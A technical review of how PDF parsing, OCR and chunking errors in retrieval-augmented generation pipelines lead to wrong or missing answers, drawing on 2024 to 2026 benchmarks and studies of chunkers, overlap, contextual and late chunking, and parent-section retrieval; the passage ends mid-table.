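In *GDP.pdf*, Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) asked professionals in ten fields to write questions about PDFs from their own work, such as benefits packets, leases and building plans. They kept the 100 questions on which at least two leading models made a serious mistake. They ran 17 models five times on each question and its PDF. An answer passed only if it met every item on an expert's list of requirements. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7% of the time, and three models passed 2% of the time.

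The most common error was reading the wrong cell, row or column, mainly in tables with merged cells or stacked headers. One question was how an employee's plan costs would change after adding a dependent. The answer depended on the employee's length of service, and one model used the figures for the wrong length of service. Another model found the right part of the table but reported numbers that weren't in it. On a set of building plans, models read the wrong row or column of the window schedule, so they counted the wrong windows on the drawing.

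These pass rates are weak evidence of how models perform on everyday questions, because Garre and colleagues selected questions that models got wrong. Stronger models have also appeared since July. The ranking of error types is more informative, but it comes from a qualitative analysis that gives no count for each one.

Chauhan's system had a different task, which was to find scientific papers, cite the right pages and answer questions about them, sometimes by filling in a table. On the test table questions, it scored 0.421 for rows and 0.242 for cell accuracy. In the development examples that Chauhan inspected, the main causes of errors were misread numbers in dense tables and values that depended on several levels of headers.

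Chauhan concludes that the system usually finds the row labels but not the values inside the rows, but a row score of 0.421 suggests that it often missed the rows too. The scores also cover the whole task, including finding the papers. Across all the test questions, the system found only about three quarters of the papers it needed, so some cells were probably wrong or missing before it read any table.

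### Missing rows

A parser that leaves rows out can do as much damage as one that mixes them up. If a parser drops the valves row from the invented table, the system will report the company's total revenue as 4.21 million euros instead of 6.05 million.

Two cases from *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) show how differently systems can behave when this happens. *ExtractBench Pro* tested 18 systems on 100 synthetic documents with a total of 2,622 pages, giving each system a list of fields to fill in. Ten were coding agents, which can write and run programs to read a document, and eight were configurations of commercial extraction services. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of the documents without an error.

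OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna returned 91 of the 1,277 rows of results in a patient record, with a note that it had included only the first weekly report. The extraction service Reducto returned one or two revenue rows per company from an investor report that had up to 52 per company. The paper mentions no warning from Reducto.

An operator who sees Luna's statement can run the extraction again or look up the other weeks. Reducto's rows give the operator no reason to check, since a company could plausibly have two revenue rows. In their review of the coding agents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues read each agent's final message as well as its data, but a pipeline that stores the 91 rows and discards the message would hide the omission from its users.

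Blank fields are easier to spot than missing rows, which leave no gap in the table. On a report about a building's ventilation, Luna left 72 values empty, with the explanation that the totals couldn't be worked out from the diagram. The service Extend listed every circuit in a record of fibre-optic cables but left the losses and lengths empty. Even without an explanation, an empty cell shows where a value is missing.

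Zhang, Xu and colleagues work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, one of the services they tested. They designed the documents to be difficult, ran each system once per document, and closely reviewed cases where the systems disagreed most. The two examples therefore show that these errors can happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### Wrong readings of a correct table

If a system gives the 2024 figure of 1.48 million euros as the 2025 figure for valves, the parser may have swapped the year headers, or the model may have taken the wrong year's figure from a correctly extracted table. A better parser would prevent only the first error. To find the cause, someone has to compare the chunk with the page. If the chunk has the years in the right order, the mistake came later.

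*GDP.pdf* can't separate errors in conversion from errors by the model, because each provider converted the whole PDFs in its own way before the model read them. Garre and colleagues also report that most failures didn't divide cleanly into errors of perception and errors of reasoning.

The second cause is easier to see in FinQA, a question set that supplies tables from company reports as text, so no parser can damage them during the test. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) sorted FinQA errors by type for a basic system and for an improved one that writes and runs code for its calculations. Arithmetic errors fell from 208 to 25. Errors in selecting data fell by only about a third, and errors involving several tables went from 76 to 77. These last two types made up 58.5% of the remaining errors. Even with clean tables, the improved system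 made more errors in choosing numbers than in calculating with them.

The balance was similar in *FinMMDocR* (2025), another financial test, where models had to read complex visual documents. In 78 of the 100 cases examined, the model failed to find or extract the right figures, for example because it confused rows with columns or missed a footnote in small print. In 44 cases, including some of the same ones, it made errors in applying financial knowledge.

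A correct copy of a document can also contain several versions of the same table. One document in *ExtractBench Pro* imitates an investor's report of its holdings, followed by amendments. The original table gives 181,170 for one holding, but a later amendment replaces the whole table and gives 164,865. A note near the beginning states that such an amendment overrides the earlier tables. A system that ignores the last replacement and uses the original table gets 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong, even if it copies every digit correctly.

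### Results from medical trials

Medical researchers extract trial results from papers to combine them, and data in tables seems especially prone to extraction errors. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* compared ChatGPT with Elicit, an AI research assistant. In the few cases where both tools got the same item wrong, the data was always in a table.

The way a system uses its model can matter as much as the model itself. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports that a model made errors when extracting results from the IPSOS trial in a single step. Of the 12 rows, one for each subgroup of patients, it left out two and made at least one error in eight others. The same model recovered the whole table when the researchers' own system split the work into stages, so the failure wasn't due to an unreadable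 source. *EviStreams* (2026), a tool for medical reviews, similarly identifies the drug and dose for each row before filling in the other cells, which is meant to stop values from ending up in the wrong row.

Omissions may be far more common than wrong values. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* tested language models on data extraction for meta-analyses and found that 87.8% of the errors were missing fields and 10.3% were incorrect values. One incorrect value was a control group of 32 patients where the source paper had 17. The percentages cover extraction from text as well as tables.

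*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through to finished reviews. A meta-analysis pools results from several trials, and each result has to match the review question in its treatments, patients, outcome, time point and method of analysis. If a trial reports both deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days, a system that confuses the two will copy a figure that appears in the paper but measures the wrong thing for the review.

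Xie, Li and their colleagues traced the stored outputs of three systems and found that mismatched or missing results could change the numbers used in the statistics, and that these errors carried through to the final report. A damaged table could cause such a mismatch, but a system could also make one with a perfect copy of the trial report.

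## Errors introduced by chunking

Even if the parser gets every character and cell right, cutting the text into chunks can still separate a sentence or table from the lines that explain it.

### Where chunkers cut

A fixed-size chunker cuts text after a set number of tokens or characters, even in the middle of a sentence. Many systems make neighbouring chunks overlap, as OpenAI's service does by default. A sentence-based chunker groups whole sentences, for example five at a time.

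Recursive chunkers first split text at paragraph breaks. If a piece is still too long, they split it at line breaks and then, if necessary, at spaces.

Semantic chunkers try to split text where the topic changes. A typical one turns each sentence into a vector, compares neighbouring sentences and cuts where the similarity drops below a threshold. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski et al., 2026) also describes LumberChunker, which uses a language model to find where the topic shifts.

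A structure-aware chunker, such as the one Ali and colleagues built, follows the headings and tables that the parser found. If the parser missed a heading, the chunker will miss it too. Hierarchical chunkers also record which paragraphs belong to which section, so the system can search small pieces and give the model the larger section around each match.

### Correct text in a misleading chunk

Suppose a fixed-size chunker reaches its limit just after the title of the invented table. The title, "Revenue by segment, thousands of euros", becomes the last line of a chunk about something else. The next chunk begins like this:

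```
|        | 2025  | 2024  |
|--------|-------|-------|
| Pumps  | 4,210 | 3,960 |
| Valves | 1,840 | 1,480 |
```

Chunking can separate a table's rows from the title that gives the units as thousands. If a user asks what valves earned in 2025, the chunk with the rows matches well because it contains both "Valves" and "2025". The chunk with the title is mostly about whatever came before the table, so the retriever may well leave it out. The model then finds 1,840, takes the currency from another part of the report, and answers that valves earned 1,840 euros instead of 1.84 million.

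Every character in the chunk is correct, and every number is under the right header. The only fault is where the chunk starts. Joining the chunks back together would reproduce the whole page, so comparing characters would not reveal it.

This is easy to miss in an evaluation. In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Singh (2026) tested nine combinations of parser and chunker on four Indian government documents, with 800 questions. Each question came with one or more passages copied from the document as evidence. Depending on the combination, 98.3% to 99.8% of this evidence appeared in some chunk, and Singh concludes that all nine preserve the text well. But the test counts a passage as present if a chunk contains 80% of its words, regardless of what happened to the surrounding text, so the row for valves would pass without its title.

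Chunking can separate a statement from the context needed to interpret it. If a travel policy allows business class on flights of more than six hours and the next paragraph makes an exception for trainees, a cut between the two leaves a chunk with the rule but not the exception. A contract clause can lose the heading that limits it to one type of customer, and "the current rate is 4%" can lose the date at the top of the page. When a long table fills several chunks, the later rows have no column headers unless the chunker repeats them.

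Some of these losses are easier to notice than others. Leung and colleagues describe a chunk that began just after the sentence introducing a holiday company's online booking platform. When asked what the platform was, the system replied that this was not specified, which is unhelpful but not false. In another case, the system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer mentioned only "the country", so the retriever missed it and the system gave a vague answer about location and climate.

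A table separated from its unit, or a rule separated from its exception, is more dangerous than a visibly incomplete chunk because it looks complete. The model therefore has no cue in the chunk to qualify or withhold its answer.

Chunks can also be too large. Leung and colleagues asked a model how a cleaning company safeguards its assets, which the documents didn't explain. The retrieved chunks covered several topics, including the company's plans for dealing with competition and regulation, and the model presented those plans as the answer.

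### How often cuts do harm

*Adaptive Chunking* (de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero, 2026) measured how often chunk boundaries separated text that belongs together in 33 legal, technical and social science documents. On average, five-sentence chunks separated 13.7% of pronouns from the names they referred to, compared with 1.0% for a recursive chunker with a target of 1,100 tokens. The five-sentence chunks also split 38.1% of blocks, such as paragraphs, tables, and titles together with their text, compared with 8.7% for a semantic chunker and 1.9% for the recursive one.

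Some systems discard text during chunking. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split short passages into chunks without overlap and discarded leftover pieces of fewer than 20 tokens. With 80-token chunks, the answers to 23 of 500 questions were lost before any search took place, compared with 3 for 140-token chunks.

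The share of wrong answers caused by chunking is hard to measure. Leung and colleagues built an automatic classifier that attributed 239 of 832 errors (28.7%) to chunking, but its choice of the responsible stage matched that of human annotators in only 57.8% of cases. The annotators attributed 77 of the 377 errors they confirmed, or about 20%, to chunking. On a second dataset, the classifier found no chunking errors because people had already divided those documents into self-contained passages.

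The researchers then replaced fixed-size chunks with recursive ones and passed more chunks to the model. Total errors fell from 832 to 534, and those the classifier labeled as chunking errors fell from 239 to 88. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much the new chunker contributed.

### Better chunks and better answers

Many comparisons of chunkers measure only whether a search finds the right text. Studies that grade the answers are more useful here because they measure how often a system gives a wrong answer.

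*Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (Türkel, Korkmaz and Bayrak, 2026) tested every combination of three chunkers, five embedding models and two language models (GPT-4o mini and qwen-plus) on 300 questions about three Turkish documents. Another language model graded the resulting 9,000 answers. The structure-aware chunker, from Docling, keeps tables whole. The last column below leaves out FastText, an older word-based embedding model that led to correct answers only 27.6% of the time.

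| Chunker | Average chunk length, characters | Correct answers, all five embedding models | Correct answers, without FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 1,451 | 64.1% | 73.7% |
| Semantic | 1,019 | 65.8% | 77.9% |
| Structure-aware | 3,195 | 74.4% | 83.1% |

The structure-aware chunker's lead over the fixed-size one grew to 17.0 points on questions about tables. On the document that was mostly text, the three chunkers were within 2.1 points of each other. These results fit the idea that fixed-size chunking does the most harm when it separates numbers from their headers.

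But the system retrieved the same number of chunks each time, and the structure-aware chunks were more than twice as long as the fixed-size ones, so they gave the model much more text. The experiment can't separate the benefit of whole tables from the benefit of extra text.

De Moura Júnior and colleagues instead chose a chunker for each document. They scored the candidates on five measures, including the two for separated pronouns and broken blocks. GPT-4.1 wrote 99 questions, answered them from the ten best chunks and graded the answers. It had instructions to decline to answer if the chunks didn't contain enough information.

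With the chosen chunkers, the model answered 65 questions, and its answers scored 78.0% on average. It answered 49 questions with a standard recursive chunker, with an average score of 70.1%, and 49 with whole pages as chunks, with an average score of 73.3%.

These averages make the improvement in accuracy look larger than it was. If each answer is worth one mark, the answers lost about 14 marks in total with the chosen chunkers, 15 with the recursive chunker and 13 with whole pages. The total error, which is what matters for silent failures, hardly changed. Better chunking seems mainly to have replaced refusals with good answers.

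### Whether semantic chunking repays its cost

A semantic chunker runs every sentence through an embedding model before the system can build its index. Śmigielski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qu and colleagues, which concluded that the gains were too inconsistent to justify the extra computation.

Their own tests, which used bge-m3 as the retriever and GPT-OSS-20B to write and grade the answers, also support this. A semantic chunker averaged 3.86 out of 5 across eight datasets, compared with 3.76 for fixed-size chunks of 512 with an overlap of 50. The semantic chunker took an average of 4.9 minutes per dataset, while the fixed-size chunker took less than a second. LumberChunker hit the 48-hour time limit on seven of the 11 datasets used in the retrieval tests.

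The average combines results that differ by kind of text. On GutenQA, a set of questions about books, the semantic chunker scored 3.65 and the fixed-size one 3.30. On the encyclopedia questions in SQuAD, the fixed-size chunker scored 0.01 higher. A few minutes of computing also matters little for a collection that rarely changes.

The case against semantic chunking is stronger for larger collections. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on collections of up to 6 million documents, with three embedding models. In all 12 combinations of collection, size and model in the main table, searching semantic chunks found fewer of the relevant documents in the top 100 results than searching plain fixed-size chunks. The largest gap was about nine percentage points.

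Caspari and colleagues measured only retrieval and gave credit for finding the right document even if the chunk came from the wrong part of it. Their results therefore don't show whether the model would have received the answer.

The number of chunks also affects search time. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026) reports that a semantic chunker produced 10,685 chunks, compared with 911 from a structure-aware one. Searches averaged 846 milliseconds with the semantic chunks and 431 milliseconds with the structure-aware ones.

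Allamraju, Chitale and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claims for semantic chunking in *Breaking It Down*. They trained their own semantic chunkers on pairs of sentences from biomedical papers, some from the same section and some from different sections. On 115 papers, one of these chunkers had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.30 to 0.36, depending on the embedding model, while four standard chunkers scored 0.01 or less. Mean reciprocal rank is higher when the right passage appears nearer the top of the results.

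Scores so close to zero suggest that the test put the standard chunkers at a disadvantage, perhaps through the way it matched chunks to the reference passages. The answers support this, because with one of the three embedding models, fixed-size chunks produced the highest scores on all five measures of similarity to the reference answers. The trained chunkers did better on other datasets, but the similarity scores mostly measure shared wording and are weak evidence that a figure is right.

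The Turkish study offers somewhat better support. Türkel and colleagues found no significant difference between semantic and fixed-size chunks, but that result depends partly on FastText, which did much worse with semantic chunks. With the other four embedding models, semantic chunks scored 4.2 points higher. The researchers didn't test that difference for significance.

*Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer, 2026) found that semantic chunks did worst, but this adds little to either side. The study used only ten questions about 13 theses, and the software failed to produce 44% of the scores for whether the retrieved text supported the answer.

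Semantic chunking seems a poor default, though it may help with long narratives that have few headings. For documents with many tables, the evidence favours keeping each table whole.

### Overlap and labels

Several methods are designed to restore a chunk's context. None of them corrects errors from earlier steps, and changing the chunker does not remove OCR damage.

The simplest fix is to overlap the chunks. If each chunk repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before, a chunk that would have ended just after a table's title now includes the table too. But the next chunk may still start just below the title, so the index holds one copy of the table with the unit given in the title and one without it, and the retriever can return either. Overlap also can't help rows that are further from the title than the length of the overlap, as some may be in a long table.

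Studies disagree on whether overlap between chunks improves retrieval. Singh found that 32 tokens of overlap raised the share of evidence in the top five chunks from about 0.87 to 0.90, while 64 tokens did worse than 32. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) reports that, with a fixed limit on the amount of retrieved text, overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens lowered the share of evidence found by 3.0 and 3.9 points in English, though the 3.0-point drop could be due to chance. Repeated text probably took up space that other evidence could have used. Both studies measured only retrieval.

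A system can also copy the document title or section heading into each chunk. This takes few resources, and in Caspari and colleagues' main table it improved on plain chunks in nine of the 12 combinations. The best retrieval result in Singh's study also came from chunks labeled with their document and section.

Section labels are reliable only if the software finds the headings correctly. One of Singh's parsers adds the most recent heading it found to every paragraph. If such a parser misses a heading, it labels the paragraphs below with the previous section's heading. A clause about business customers might then carry the heading "Private customers", which is worse than having no heading.

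### Context written by a model

In contextual chunking, which Anthropic proposed in 2024, a language model reads the document and writes a short introduction for each chunk. For the invented table, it might write, "Revenue by segment from the 2025 annual report, in thousands of euros." The introduction restores the unit and helps the retriever by adding words that a user might search for.

But the introduction can be wrong. If the model takes the unit from another table and writes "millions of euros", the system will answer that valves earned 1.84 billion euros, and that answer would pass a groundedness check. The model could also name the wrong company or year, which is a form of the matching problem discussed in a later section. Since the system stores the introduction with the chunk, the mistake affects every later answer that uses that chunk.

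A reviewer can find such an error only if the system records which words came from the page and which came from a model, because otherwise the false unit looks like part of the document.

Caspari and colleagues tested whether these introductions improved searches, but not whether they were accurate. Contextual chunks did better than plain ones in five of nine combinations and worse in four. They estimate that writing the introductions for 10,000 documents would cost $9.60 to $14.73, depending on the provider.

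### Late chunking

Late chunking changes the vectors and leaves the text alone. An ordinary system cuts the document first, and the embedding model then reads each chunk separately. In late chunking, the model reads the whole document first and produces a vector for every token. The system then averages the token vectors within each chunk. For a chunk $c$ from a document $D$, the two vectors are

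$$v_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t \in c} h(t \mid c) \qquad v_{\text{late}} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t \in c} h(t \mid D)$$

where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the chunk and $h(t \mid c)$ is the vector for token $t$ when the model has read only the chunk. In the late version, the vector for "the country" can reflect an earlier mention of the Philippines, so a search for typhoons in the Philippines has a better chance of finding the passage.

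Late chunking doesn't restore the lost unit. The table's vector can reflect the words "thousands of euros", but the language model receives the chunk's text, which still lacks them. Late chunking could make the wrong answer more likely, because it makes the incomplete table easier to find.

Late chunking also found fewer relevant documents than plain chunks in all 12 combinations in Caspari and colleagues' main table. It needs a lot of memory, since the system has to hold the vectors for every token until it averages them.

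### Retrieving the parent section

The most direct remedy is to search small chunks but give the model the whole section that contains them. If the section includes both the title and the table, the model also receives the unit as written in the document.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiChunk*, built a version that does this selectively. They trained a language model to find sections and subsections, then cut these into small pieces. When a search returns pieces of a section, the system replaces them with the whole section if three conditions hold:

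- The search has returned at least two pieces of the section.
- Together, those pieces are at least as long as a threshold.
- The whole section fits in the remaining space.

The threshold is

$$\theta = \frac{L}{3}\left(1 + \frac{u}{B}\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the section, $u$ is the amount of retrieved text so far and $B$ is the limit on retrieved text. It rises from a third of the section to two thirds as the space fills up. For a section of 1,200 tokens, with a quarter of the space already in use, the threshold is 500 tokens. Three pieces of 200 tokens would be enough to bring in the whole section.

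Lu and colleagues tested the hierarchical method on 659 questions whose evidence filled a large part of one section. They used bge-m3 as the retriever, Qwen3-32B to write the answers and a limit of 4,096 tokens. With this method, the answers covered 68.1% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 63.2% for fixed-size chunks and 61.1% for semantic chunks. Without the merging step, coverage fell to 63.9%, so most of the gain came from returning whole sections.

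The questions favour this method because answering them requires most of a section. On GutenQA, where the evidence is usually a sentence or two, the method and fixed-size chunks both scored about 44.9 for answers. The measure of covered facts counts omissions but not false statements, so it doesn't show whether the method prevents errors like the lost unit.

The first condition could prevent the system from correcting that error. A question about valves may match only the piece with the table. Because the results would then contain only one piece of the section, the system wouldn't retrieve the rest, including the title. A simpler rule that always returns the whole section would restore the title.

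However, whole sections take up more space and may bring in unrelated material, as with the cleaning company. In Muthyam's tests, retrieving five chunks instead of three raised the share of questions for which the right source appeared from 77.8% to 83.4%, but the average answer score fell from 0.540 to 0.426. The model was FLAN-T5 base, a small, older one with room for only about 450 tokens of retrieved text, so current models probably handle the extra material better.

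## How extraction errors affect retrieval and answers

Damaged text can spoil an answer in two ways. The retriever may miss the chunk that contains the answer, or it may find the chunk and pass its damaged content to the model.

### Missing and damaged evidence

One misread character on the invented page could have either effect. If the parser writes "Va1ves", a keyword search for what valves earned in 2025 loses its match on "valves", and the table may drop out of the results. If the parser writes 1,340 instead of 1,840, the search works almost as well as before, because the question doesn't contain the figure it asks for. The model then receives the table and answers that valves earned 1.34 million euros instead of 1.84 million.

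Retrieval therefore gives little protection against errors in the answer itself. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), an extra digit made a software timeout ten times as long, which could still look like a sensible setting.

Damaged evidence also seems more likely than missing evidence to produce a specific wrong answer. If the table is missing, the model can decline to answer, use another chunk or rely on what it learned in training. The damaged table supplies a wrong figure under the right labels, with no obvious sign of the error. This is an inference, not a measured result. Testing it would require tracing individual extraction errors through retrieval and counting refusals and wrong answers separately for missing and damaged evidence. The studies below measure only parts of this.

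### Perfect text compared with parser output

In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test set called OHRBench to measure how parsing affects both retrieval and answers. It has 8,561 pages from 1,261 PDFs in seven areas, including law, finance and textbooks. Expert annotators corrected a machine transcript of the pages to produce a reference text. GPT-4o wrote questions from that text, and 8,498 remained after checks.

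The researchers then ran the same systems on the reference text and on the output of six parsers. These are the results for the reference text and the four parsers with the best answers:

| Text | Evidence retrieved | Answer score, correct page supplied | Answer score, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
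| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |

The answer scores are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. With the best parser, the whole system scored 5.0 points lower than it did on perfect text, a 14% drop.

The middle column shows the effect of damaged evidence alone, because the model received the correct page every time. Even the best parser lowered the score by 6.4 points. The drop in the retrieved evidence score, from 70.0 to 59.2, is harder to interpret because this score compares the retrieved text with the correct passage. It therefore also falls when the retriever finds the right chunk but the parser has garbled its words.

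The best parser overall did not score highest on every type of question. On questions that required joining separated paragraphs, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 8.8 and MinerU scored 17.8, compared with 18.7 for the reference text. On charts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 19.0 and MinerU scored 9.3.

These answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, two small models from 2024. Their size and age probably help explain why the score was only 36.1 even with perfect text. The parsers also have newer versions, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

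In a second experiment, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of damage separately. To create semantic noise, which changes the content, they distorted page images in eight ways and ran three parsers on them. To create formatting noise, they changed only the markup of the reference text, for example by adding bold commands or extra spaces in formulas. They measured damage as the share of questions whose supporting passage no longer closely matched the original.

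When semantic noise affected more than 60% of the questions, the performance of most retrievers and models fell by nearly half. Formatting noise had little effect on questions about plain text, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts, it lowered retrieval scores by up to 12.7% and answer scores by up to 9.1%.

The choice of table markup involved a trade-off between retrieval and answer quality. Retrievers did worse with HTML tables than with Markdown ones, but the models gave worse answers from Markdown because it can't represent merged cells.

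### The contract without its strikethrough

OHRBench treats bold and italic markup as irrelevant to meaning, which is usually reasonable, but some formatting does change the meaning. Sun, Wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, give the example of a contract that sets a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day. Two other terms, 90 days and $5,000, are still on the page but crossed out.

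The OCR software extracted all the text in the contract but dropped the strikethrough lines. The deadline became "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and the penalty became "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model could not determine which terms applied and attributed the conflicting terms to "drafting errors" in the contract, although the original was clear.

This answer warns the user that something is wrong, but it gives the wrong cause, so the user might ask a lawyer to fix the contract instead of opening the page. The result could have been worse if the crossed-out terms had been in a separate chunk, because the model might then have received only the $5,000 penalty, with nothing to suggest that it no longer applied.

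The example comes from a paper about InduOCRBench, a test set of 570 documents (3,402 pages). The researchers sampled 10,000 documents from industry and deliberately over-represented 11 difficult types. They tested ten parsers and passed each one's output to the same RAG system, in which GPT-5 answered from the ten best chunks. Another model graded the answers. The table shows average scores for six of the types.

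| Type of document | Parsing score, % | Answer accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Meaningful formatting | 82.9 | 52.8 |
| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Historical books | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Tables that cross pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |

Parsers scored slightly higher on documents with meaningful formatting than on watermarked ones, but answers based on the formatted documents were 37 points less accurate. An operator who checked only the parsing scores would have expected worse answers from the watermarked documents.

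The design of the test explains part of this difference. According to the project's repository, Qihoo360's *InduOCRBench* (2026), the parsing scores use reference transcripts with the formatting removed, so a parser loses no marks for dropping strikethrough. But the questions about these documents refer to underlined, bold or red text, which a system can't identify from plain text. The researchers wrote these questions by hand, whereas GPT-5 wrote the questions for the other document types.

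The 30-point gap shows that a good parsing score can hide damage that matters. But the harm to everyday questions about the same documents is probably smaller, because many of those questions wouldn't depend on the formatting.

### How much each route contributes

Sun and colleagues also compared the output of the parser PaddleOCR-VL with perfect text, measuring both context recall, which is how much of the necessary evidence is in the retrieved passages, and the accuracy of the final answers. If extraction errors mainly prevent the system from retrieving the evidence, recall and accuracy should fall by about the same amount, but if the retrieved evidence itself contains errors, accuracy should fall further.

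| Type of document | Fall in recall, points | Fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Very long or very wide pages | about 22 | 20 to 22 |
| Several columns | 19.6 | 32.0 |
| Tables that cross pages | 11.1 | 22.0 |
| Meaningful formatting | 10.6 | 41.2 |

On very long and very wide pages, missing evidence could account for nearly all the lost accuracy. On documents with meaningful formatting, it could account for only about a quarter, even if every point of lost recall lowered accuracy by a point. Most of the remaining loss presumably occurred because the system retrieved the right words without the formatting needed to interpret them. These estimates are rough because they come from subtracting averages, and the paper doesn't trace individual questions through both retrieval and answering.

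The paper gives two different accuracies for perfect text and doesn't explain the difference. A comparison of parsers puts it at 100% for every type of document, while a later experiment gives an average of 89.76%. The paper's other figures fit the lower figure better. In the later experiment, accuracy with the parser's text is 73.54%, which is 16.22 points below 89.76%, and the paper reports the same 16.22 points as the average gap between perfect text and OCR. For documents with meaningful formatting, adding the reported 41.19-point fall to the parser's accuracy of 40.32% gives about 81.5% for perfect text, not 100%.

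So 89.76% is probably the raw accuracy. The 100% could come from rescaling the scores or from keeping only questions that the system answered correctly with perfect text. Readers who took the 100% literally would blame the parser for every error, but the raw figures suggest that about one answer in ten would be wrong even with perfect text. It is also unclear whether the answer accuracies for the six document types are raw or adjusted.

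In *PIXELRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined where a text-based system failed on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using Wikipedia as the document collection. In 36.6% of the failures, the parser had removed the answer from the text. In another 55.2%, the answer was in the index but not in the top three results. In the remaining 8.2%, the model received the evidence but still failed to answer correctly.

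Missing evidence therefore accounted for about 92% of these failures, though bad parsing didn't necessarily cause all of them. One common cause was the summary box beside a Wikipedia article. The parser flattened it into text so full of keywords that it matched almost any question about the subject and pushed the useful paragraph down the results.

The 8.2% includes the kind of error that is hardest to notice. One page listed a person's honours by year, but the parser dropped the grouping, and the model assigned an honour to the wrong year. Damaged evidence may well account for a larger share of failures on scanned documents, because OCR can misread an 8 as a 3. A web parser can lose a table, but it doesn't misread characters because it copies them from stored text.

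### Correct answers from damaged text

A model can sometimes work around an error. It can read "Va1ves" as "valves", and a sentence elsewhere in the report might repeat a figure that the parser garbled in a table. Sun and colleagues use this to explain why answer accuracy on watermarked pages was higher than the parsing score.

The two scores alone can't establish that the model compensates for extraction errors. A parsing score counts damage anywhere on a page, while a question may depend on only a few words. If a watermark spoils a fifth of the text and the answer is in the rest, the model can answer correctly without compensating for the damage.

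Zhang, Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect by checking whether the passage behind each question was damaged. In their tests with severe noise, about half of the questions that Qwen2 7B answered correctly had a damaged passage, though the damage may not have affected the words that contained the answer.

In their comparison of model sizes, the larger Qwen2 72B answered an additional 9.4% of questions correctly despite formatting noise in the passages, but only an additional 3.5% despite semantic noise. Stronger models seem better at ignoring stray markup than at recovering changed content, probably because markup leaves the content in place.

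A model can recover a changed number only if it has a clue from somewhere else. If the invented table gave a total of 6,050 for 2025, a model could add 4,210 and 1,340 and find that the sum is 500 short. Without a total or another mention of the figure, even a model that reads text very well couldn't tell that 1,340 was wrong.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Most of the accuracy scores above don't distinguish between a false answer, a refusal and an incomplete answer, and neither does the drop that Chen and colleagues measured with their structural probe. This matters because a refusal is not a silent failure.

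*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) reports refusals separately. The main tests used 847 answerable questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B the correct pages each time, so retrieval played no part. They varied only the form of the pages:

| What the model received | Correct, % | Refused, % | Remainder, % |
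|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored in the PDF | 31.9 | 26.3 | 41.8 |
| Parser's text | 38.8 | 17.2 | 44.0 |
| Parser's text and page images | 52.5 | 6.2 | 41.3 |
| Page images only | 45.6 | 7.1 | 47.3 |

The remainder is 100 minus the other two columns. It is mostly wrong answers, with some incomplete ones. It is approximate because the researchers graded correctness and refusals in separate passes.

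Adding page images to the parser's text raised accuracy by 13.7 points, mostly by replacing refusals with correct answers. The share of responses that were neither correct nor refusals fell by less than three points. Individual answers may have changed in other ways, but overall the system became much more useful while remaining almost as likely to mislead.

Two examples from the study suggest why some damage leads to refusals and some to wrong answers. In one, the answer was on a page that contained only a chart. The parser returned a placeholder for the image, and the model replied that it couldn't interpret the chart.

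In the other, a guidebook listed 13 market areas under Los Angeles, numbered 14 to 26. Two parsers kept all 13 names but flattened the list, and the model answered that there were 26. A third parser kept the rows separate, which led to the right answer. The model also answered correctly when the researchers added the page image to one of the flattened versions.

The missing chart left an obvious gap, while the flattened list still looked like a list. This fits the idea that damaged evidence is more likely than missing evidence to produce a specific wrong answer, but two selected examples can't show how often this happens.

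Missing evidence can also lead to unsupported answers. The researchers asked 244 questions that the documents couldn't answer and gave the model three pages chosen by keyword search. Without special instructions, it refused 45.5% of the time, so a retrieval failure could lead this fairly small model to give an unsupported answer about as often as it refuses. Telling the model to refuse when evidence was missing raised its refusal rate on these questions to 74.6%, but also raised refusals on answerable questions from 6.2% to 27.7%.

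### Giving the model the page itself

An obvious alternative to error-prone text conversion is to let the model read images of the pages. Sun and colleagues tried a partial version in which the system still searched the extracted text, but GPT-5 then read images of the retrieved pages instead of their text. The table shows average accuracy.

| Text used for the search | GPT-5 reads text, % | GPT-5 reads page images, % |
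|---|---|---|
| OCR output | 73.54 | 52.92 |
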